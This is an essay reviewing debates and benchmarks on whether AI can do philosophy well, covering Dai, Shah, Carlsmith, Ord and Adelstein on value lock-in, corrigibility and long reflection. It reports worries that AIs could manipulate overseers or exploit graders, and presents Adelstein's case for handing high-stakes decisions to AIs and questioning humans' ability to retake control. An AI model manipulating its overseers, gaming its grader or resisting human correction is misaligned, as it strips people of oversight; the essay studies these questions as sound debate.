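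In terms of Dai's model, the ladder depends almost entirely on part B. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the gap between recognizing and producing good work might close at some level, and that skill might not lead to truth. A perfect Kantian and a perfect utilitarian could be equally good philosophers and never agree. Errors could also accumulate, since a grader that rates a certain kind of bad argument highly will tend to produce successors that make such arguments.

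*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) suggests how this could happen. The researchers had a language model, Qwen 3.6-27B, grade critiques that a human expert had already rated as nearly worthless. The model gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29 percent of the AI-written critiques, but to only 10 percent of the human-written ones. After training on expert ratings, it gave none of them such a high score. The bias may come partly from the dataset, because earlier AI graders had helped select the AI-written critiques. The training result is encouraging for the first rung of the ladder, where experts can supply the ratings. The higher rungs have no such experts, and the researchers expect that models trained to score well with a grader like this would find ways to exploit it.

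The human graders on the first rung may have biases too. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) describes a three-year study of 16 philosophy scholars who assessed anonymized philosophical responses and discussed AI in interviews. As they came to recognize AI's formal competence, they narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have been learning what matters in philosophy, or changing their criteria so that AI would still fall short, and the study is too small to show which.

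### Shulman's plan

Bentham's Bulldog thinks a proposal by Carl Shulman is arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or set of rules for forming beliefs. One might give great weight to intuitions, for example, while another might favor simple theories even when they fit the data less closely. Developers would test all of them on questions with checkable answers, in fields like physics and forecasting. They would then ask the AI that did best the questions that can't be checked, and trust its answers.

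The plan fails if good reasoning about checkable questions differs from good reasoning about uncheckable ones. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of ethics, where an AI might need the right starting intuitions, which no amount of forecasting skill would supply. The test also could not separate two constitutions that yield the same predictions about everything observable but differ on whether animals have rights. An agent with the universal prior would predict extremely well, yet it can't consider that a halting oracle might exist.

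Cooper and colleagues found some evidence that skill at mathematics and coding may not carry over to philosophy. They had ten pairs of similar models judge philosophical and other conceptual arguments. One model in each pair had a "thinking" mode, which developers train largely on mathematics and coding. Thinking improved the results in six pairs, worsened them in three and made no difference in one, and the differences were generally small. The researchers' best guess was that training on checkable problems does not generalize to conceptual ones. But they also found that more capable models were usually better judges, which Shulman's plan depends on. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and were far from superintelligent, so the results are weak evidence about whether the plan would eventually work.

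### What the tests have measured

There are still few tests of philosophical ability, and most measure how well models judge or understand arguments, not whether they reach true conclusions. Cooper and colleagues chose this approach because nobody can mark an answer to "is utilitarianism true?", but people on both sides can often agree that an objection to utilitarianism is a good one.

One item in their dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is a mistake because the premise only reports what she believes. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4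 gave it 0.9. The experts gave 0.95 or higher to a better critique, which is that the hidden moral claim is in the second premise.

To check whether such ratings are more than personal taste, four to six people independently rated 52 critiques and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They reduced nearly all their large disagreements to 0.3 or less, and only three stayed large. In at least one case, they largely agreed on how strong a critique was but disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. This supports the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, although the group was small and other raters might have agreed less.

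By August 2026 the dataset, now called LMCA, had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined it with two other tests into one score, with LMCA weighted at 60 percent and the others at 20 percent each. Random guessing scores 0, and the estimated ceiling is about 91. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

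The LMCA part depends on how closely a model's overall ratings correlate with the experts', according to the research group Epoch AI. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model scores well if it judges arguments much as Cooper and a few colleagues do. The second test, ACCoRD, checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't consider "A and B" more likely than A alone. Inconsistency is a clear sign of bad reasoning, but a model with perfectly consistent opinions could still be wrong about everything.

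The third test, DTBench, covers decision problems in which an agent's choice gives information about what similar agents, such as its copies, will do. Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98 percent of the test's 407 scored questions. Guessing would get 40 percent, according to Epoch AI. Another 130 questions are about which decision theory a model favours, and they aren't scored because they have no agreed answers. So the models understand these problems very well, but the test can't measure whether they could settle the disputes that made Dai give up on decision theory.

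Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested a more basic skill. They gave twelve models either the premises or the conclusion of a standard argument in ethics and asked for the missing part. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on a scale where 1 means finding every correct claim and adding no wrong ones. Much of the shortfall came from the question format. Claude Opus 4.5's score on the questions that asked for premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66 when the researchers said how many to look for. Removing the source text barely lowered scores and often raised them, which suggests that the models already knew the arguments from training. The researchers had no human scores for comparison.

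None of these tests requires a model to produce original philosophy. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, notes that journals have published AI-written articles. But AI-generated submissions have also flooded some journals, so a few acceptances prove little. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes a prototype called Pensatura, which records the premises of each argument, how they support its conclusion and what objections they face. It uses the proof checker Lean for arguments it can formalize. Lean can verify an AI's mathematical proof in full, but in philosophy it can check only that a conclusion follows from its premises, not that the premises are true.

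Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organized a more direct test, the *AI Philosophy Competition*, in which philosophers including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves are judging essays written mainly by AI. Entrants could give their systems some guidance and had to explain how they produced each essay. Entries closed on October 31, 2026, and the organizers plan to announce the results at the end of January.

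## Why philosophical mistakes could become permanent

People can usually recover from philosophical mistakes. A reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* imagined a high-school student who decides that they value being a doctor because their parents would be proud. The student trains for more than ten years, then discovers in the first month of work that they hate it. The mistake is serious, but the doctor can still quit. The reader also imagined someone equally sure that they value happiness, who sends out self-copying probes to turn the whole universe into matter that feels pleasure. If this person is also mistaken, they will never realize it, because the probes will have converted them too.

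The probes are an extreme example of value lock-in, a state in which one set of values or philosophical views controls the future and nobody can correct it. Lock-in could also happen gradually. New technology raises a question that past experience doesn't settle, such as whether a copy of a mind has the same rights as the original. People or their AIs have to act before they know the answer, so they guess. If the guess is wrong, no failed experiment reveals the mistake. They write the guess into laws, train later AIs on it and settle other planets according to it. Eventually the people who might have objected lose their influence or come to share the view, so even a good argument against it no longer changes anything.

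An AI with fixed goals could make philosophical mistakes permanent sooner. A commenter on *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, a 2013 LessWrong post, pointed out that a powerful AI would protect the definition of its goal even before it had worked out what the definition implied. The commenter meant this as an advantage, since the AI could keep everyone safe while it worked out the details, but the AI would protect a mistaken definition in the same way.

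### Five routes to a good future

Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argued that a good long-term future depends on answering many philosophical questions that are hard for us. Dai knew of five ways they might be answered and thought something was likely to go wrong with each. The 2013 post had already described three of them and warned that an AI without good answers could be "stuck with making wrong or suboptimal decisions for eternity".

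The most direct route is for people to solve all the important philosophical problems themselves and program the answers into the AI, which was one of the two options Dai posed in 2010. The builders would also have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI might meet until the end of the universe, and the worry is about those nobody has thought of yet. *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* mentions two that we can already foresee: what an agent should do if it can be copied, and how it should keep its goals if it discovers that the world is made of something other than it thought.

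People could instead solve metaphilosophy, which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into the AI. The 2013 post describes this as perhaps the most promising approach, again because so few people have tried it, but gives little reason for optimism.

A third possibility is to have the AI learn philosophy from humans, or consult simulated ones, without anyone understanding how humans do philosophy. A method nobody understands is hard to test or repair. In some designs the AI would also need superhuman power before it could run the simulations, so it would be most dangerous while it still had no good philosophy to guide it. One commenter thought engineers could avoid this by waiting until they could copy human brains into computers, then testing the copies in the ordinary way. The reply was that cruder AIs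 inspired by the brain would probably arrive before accurate copies.

By 2019 other people had suggested two more routes, which made Dai slightly more optimistic. In one, humanity stops technological progress after it develops AI but before it colonizes space. It then spends thousands or millions of years on a long reflection, a period for working out its values before it does anything irreversible. Every country and company would have to stop and not resume, though each could gain by continuing. Dai thought even the shortest adequate period was probably at least a century, which is about as hard to arrange as a million years.

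The remaining route relies on corrigible AIs, which accept correction and help their users stay in control. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs protect them and obtain a fair share of the universe for them until they have solved the problems. This ends well only if enough users care and nobody's ignorance causes a disaster in the meantime.

One reader objected that "there are only N ways" arguments usually show a lack of imagination, and gave the example of a mathematical flaw that seemed unavoidable in a whole class of physical theories. Soviet physicists rejected the approach for years because of this flaw, but one of those theories became the most precise in physics, even though it is still mathematically inconsistent. Dai answered that the list was never meant to be complete, and that when people search for a long time and find only difficult approaches, this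 is some evidence that the problem is hard. That seems right, but the physics example also shows that people can sometimes succeed without fixing the foundations. When another reader made a similar point, Dai agreed there was a significant chance that we would get lucky and a pretty good future would need much less philosophy than the best possible one, but didn't want to rely on that chance.

### Can careful overseers fix the problem later?

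Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized Dai's argument for a newsletter, was most optimistic about corrigible AI. He expected that if researchers worked out how to build such AIs, enough of their overseers would care about philosophy to eventually get the answers with the AIs' help.

Dai replied that this plan also needs a defence against value corruption, in which manipulation or bad arguments change people's values in ways they would reject if they reasoned well. Somebody might use AI to do this deliberately, or it might happen by accident if an AI meant to be helpful keeps giving people persuasive but wrong arguments.

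Shah thought deliberate corruption was mainly an incentive problem for policy experts to work on. Shah expected sensible overseers to be aware of the danger of accidental corruption and warn the AI, which would then take care. Dai doubted that the overseers would be in charge. Companies compete for customers, so their AIs will probably do what users want, and users may not be careful. If AIs obeyed the companies instead, a few people would have enormous power, and power also corrupts values. Wanting to be careful also isn't enough if you don't know how. An AI that is unsure what its overseer wants is supposed to ask, but the question might change the overseer's mind for the worse.

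Shah replied that the overseer and the AI could first develop a theory of value corruption, with the AI holding back risky questions until they had finished. Shah added that people can corrupt their own values just by thinking, so the problem isn't specific to AI. The plan would work if they could build the theory without asking any risky questions. But the theory has to distinguish legitimate arguments from merely persuasive ones, so the AI would have to discuss that question with an overseer it might be misleading.

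Dai hoped that an AI that understood philosophy could repair corrupted values afterwards. An AI that took its goals from an idealized version of its users, instead of from the users as they were, might also be able to do this. Shah asked why the overseers and their corrigible AI couldn't develop one of these solutions themselves. Dai pointed out that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people have made little progress by the time AI reaches human level, the AI probably won't be able to help much. Any corruption that happened before the switch to a better design would probably remain.

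Shah replied that if metaphilosophy is simply too hard for AI to help with, working on it now won't change that, and that he saw no argument for the claim that AI can't help unless people start now. This is a good reply to what Dai had said so far, but Dai later gave a better reason for starting early. People who don't understand how philosophy works can't tell whether an AI that seems to be helping them with it is actually leading them astray. Early work could therefore be valuable even if it only taught people to recognize bad help.

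Shah remained optimistic but admitted having no good arguments for it, and took the optimistic sentence out of the newsletter.

### Will philosophy lag behind technology?

Much of the exchange depended on how AI would affect how fast philosophy advances. Shah pointed out that technology already advances faster than philosophy, so what matters is whether AI will make the gap grow faster than it would have anyway.

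Dai expected AI to advance technology more than philosophy. Experiments and real-world results keep technological research from going far wrong, so developers can safely push AI much harder there. Philosophy has no equivalent check. Companies also earn more from technical skill and will invest more in it, so AIs could end up with a worse balance of philosophical to technical ability than humans have.

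Shah thought the gap might even shrink, because experiments are slow and produce little data, while the internet is full of philosophical writing for an AI to learn from. Humans are only just capable of philosophy, and other animals can't do it, so philosophy may have more room for improvement than technology. Shah called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong. Bentham's Bulldog adds that philosophers rarely need to run physical experiments, so AIs doing philosophy could continue at full speed while huge numbers of other AIs wait for laboratory results.

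How fast AIs can produce arguments matters less than how fast anyone can find out which arguments are good. A large body of philosophical text helps an AI imitate philosophers, but the text contains many incompatible conclusions and no record of which ones are true. Dai has the better case on present evidence, since AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. But models have also steadily become better at judging philosophical arguments.

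In June 2026 Dai and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organization, discussed whether the "wisdom" of the most advanced AIs (their philosophical and strategic competence) will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. In a comment under Carlsmith's essay on human-like philosophy, Dai worried that AIs might surpass humans in most areas while their philosophy was still poor or distorted, and that by then it could be too late to stop. Dai later noticed one narrow way to avoid this, which is that the AIs might realize they were bad at philosophy, see the danger and support a pause themselves. Dai expected them to lack this strategic judgment too, though it might be easier to give them than philosophical skill.

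### Taking the next steps well

Carlsmith agrees that a good future probably requires the right answers about consciousness, ethics and decision theory, but he doesn't think anyone has to find them now, or even know how to find them. "We need to take the next few steps well," he writes, and people have never known the whole path. He thinks some researchers confuse making AI safe with guaranteeing in advance that the entire future will go well. They imagine an AI that will rule the universe forever, which would need nearly perfect philosophy. Carlsmith would rather build AIs that follow instructions and strengthen the institutions we already have.

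Such AIs would need less philosophy. It takes no sophisticated theory to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or copy itself out of its owners' control. Hard cases are also often less important. If you value life and find a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation, whatever makes it hard to say whether the pattern is alive may also make the pattern matter less. And people already get many philosophical questions wrong, including some very serious ones, without ending civilization. Carlsmith counts a mistake as existential only if it sends us permanently down the wrong path.

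Carlsmith believes an existential catastrophe could result if AIs were systematically wrong about what counts as manipulation. Direct brainwashing is clearly wrong, but nobody has a good account of when an emotional appeal becomes manipulative. Advanced AIs will be able to predict how people will respond to them far better than a parent can predict how a child will respond. Suppose an AI knows that its user will approve a plan if it describes the plan one way and reject it if it describes it another way. The AI can't settle which description is fair by asking the user, because the user's answer would also depend on how the AI phrased the question.

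Dai had raised the same difficulty with Shah, and it is a serious problem for Carlsmith's plan, which is to first build AIs that don't go rogue and then use them to work on the harder philosophical questions. That may work for questions that can wait, such as how to govern space. But Carlsmith admits that manipulation is more urgent, because the AIs helping with the research will already be able to manipulate the researchers.

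In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suggests that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take at least several decades, judging by how slowly philosophers have progressed in comparable fields. Dai therefore thinks the problem may be impossible to solve in time without a very long pause in AI development. When someone argued that a pause would be perhaps ten times as useful once AI could help with the research, Dai asked why there could be only one pause. An early pause could set a precedent and make later ones easier. The usefulness of a late pause also depends on whether people could trust the AI's help with philosophy, which Dai doubts.

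### Why almost nobody works on this

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai asked why almost no one else was working on AI's philosophical competence, even though other areas of AI safety were attracting a lot of money and talent. He had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find, and no one had mentioned the topic.

Dai described the views of four unnamed people, mostly from private conversations. Person A expected the first human-level AI to gain a big lead and, if it was aligned, to quickly copy human minds into computers and leave the philosophy to those copies. Person B had an unpublished idea for making AIs philosophically competent and was fairly sure it would work, but was too busy to write it up. Person C kept the subject in the back of their mind while working on other things. Person D considered it important and neglected, but thought they were better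 suited to making AIs do what their users intend. C and D took the problem seriously but left it to somebody else. A and B each had a solution, but A's depends on one project being far ahead of the rest, and nobody could check B's.

A commenter offered a different explanation, that studying philosophy in isolation doesn't work because humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. Physicists build particle accelerators to test their theories, and the commenter thought philosophers should similarly build companies and institutions, persuade people and learn from failure. In the commenter's view, good philosophy "should make you stronger", so somebody who had solved metaphilosophy ought to be able to do remarkable things. The commenter also expected humanity to die soon without rapid progress on regulation and AI safety, and so considered metaphilosophy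 important but less urgent.

Dai asked which philosophical questions running a company would clarify, and asked for examples of people who had successfully clarified them this way. The commenter mentioned becoming less confused about practical decisions and their own values, but gave no example of a traditional philosophical problem solved this way. Starting a company can teach you a lot about what you want and how people behave, but it is much less clear how it could help you work out whether insects matter morally. Still, if the commenter is right that abstract reasoning goes wrong without feedback, AIs that reason faster and at greater length than people could also go wrong faster, which is close to Dai's worry.

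The commenter also suspected there might be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Another reader thought this would make the work more urgent. If no method is objectively right, a more intelligent AI can't discover one that is, so people have to decide which methods they endorse before they delegate philosophical questions to it.

### The Long Self-Correction

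In July 2026, Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* proposed a name for what humanity should do instead of building extremely powerful AI now, and contrasted it with an AI pause and the long reflection. Dai objects that an AI pause doesn't specify what the pause is for or when it should end. People presumably want time to make AI safer, but Dai thinks humans aren't safe enough to build or oversee it. The long reflection suggests that we mainly need more time to think.

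Dai lists eight human flaws that more thinking might not fix. Humans have no moral theory without serious problems, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realize how bad they are. Much of human morality is a competition for status, and people often want things that only a few can have, such as power. Flattery, hero worship and plausible arguments easily mislead them. They don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to correct many of the other flaws, and they are too quick to believe in partial solutions. Dai hopes that the slow progress of the past can continue if nobody gains the power to end it.

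Toby Ord, the philosopher who describes the long reflection in *The Precipice*, replied that the two proposals are parts of the same thing. He had in mind the messy process by which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over thousands of years, not a committee of thinkers. He wants that process to continue, ideally for thousands more. People would postpone only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until they knew how to take them safely. Ord's version of the reflection includes learning more science as well as correcting human flaws. He was sympathetic to Dai's list but not fully convinced, and wasn't sure how to give "humans are bad at philosophy" a clear meaning.

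They still disagree about when humanity would be secure. Ord would first "put out the current fires" and build good defences against new ones, then settle down to think. Dai doesn't believe humanity can be secure until the correction is mostly complete, because even with every outside danger under control, people might drift into a bad set of values they couldn't escape, or become overconfident and end the process too soon. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That seems plausible for the slow moral changes of the past three thousand years, but those happened without machines that could persuade millions of people at once. Both want the process to happen before superintelligence, when the most worrying of those machines wouldn't yet exist.

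Some readers preferred a more modest goal. One thought that humanity would correct its mistakes by default as long as they stayed small and slow enough to survive. In that case, the task is to prevent irreversible mistakes, such as an AI takeover. This is easier than changing human nature, and it doesn't require anyone to say when humans have become "safe", which another reader asked about and Dai's post doesn't answer. But someone still has to recognize which steps are irreversible. Another reader suggested limiting future values to ones that people in 2026 wouldn't hate, then noticed that past civilizations using this rule might have made the obedience of wives permanent.

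### Should humans hand over the decisions?

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, shares the fear of making today's errors permanent but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In an interview with Forethought, he argued that locking in current human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale, and that letting the future drift would be barely better. He thinks the most likely route to a great future is to hand high-stakes decisions to AIs that people trust to do moral philosophy. People could elect AI representatives, such as a "President Claude", or give political rights to digital minds, which might come to outnumber humans. The handover could also happen without a formal decision, as humans gradually lost influence.

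In the guest post for Forethought, Adelstein (who writes as Bentham's Bulldog) argued that even AIs that failed to find the right moral answers would probably come closer than humans. He argued that even an AI that only matched a very good human philosopher would decide more carefully than the people likely to be in charge otherwise.

Even if an AI is better at philosophy than humans, it may be a mistake to trust it with a permanent decision. If humans are right 20 percent of the time and can try again, they may eventually do better than an AI that is right 60 percent of the time and decides only once. Adelstein's best answer is that humans may not try again. They might use their power to preserve their current values, and AI could help them do so for a very long time.

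Adelstein and Moorhouse also discussed whether humans should be able to take back control from AIs. This would let humans stop an AI whose philosophy had gone wrong, but also one that had found a moral truth they disliked, as most slave owners would have stopped an AI that told them to free their slaves. Developers might block such discoveries much earlier by training AIs not to reach moral conclusions that seem weird to humans, which could lock in a mediocre outcome. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, takes a middle position in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He would give AIs a general concern for others and have them help people reflect on their own values, without promoting any particular moral view. This approach leaves the final decision with humans, so it depends on AIs being able to help people reflect without manipulating them.
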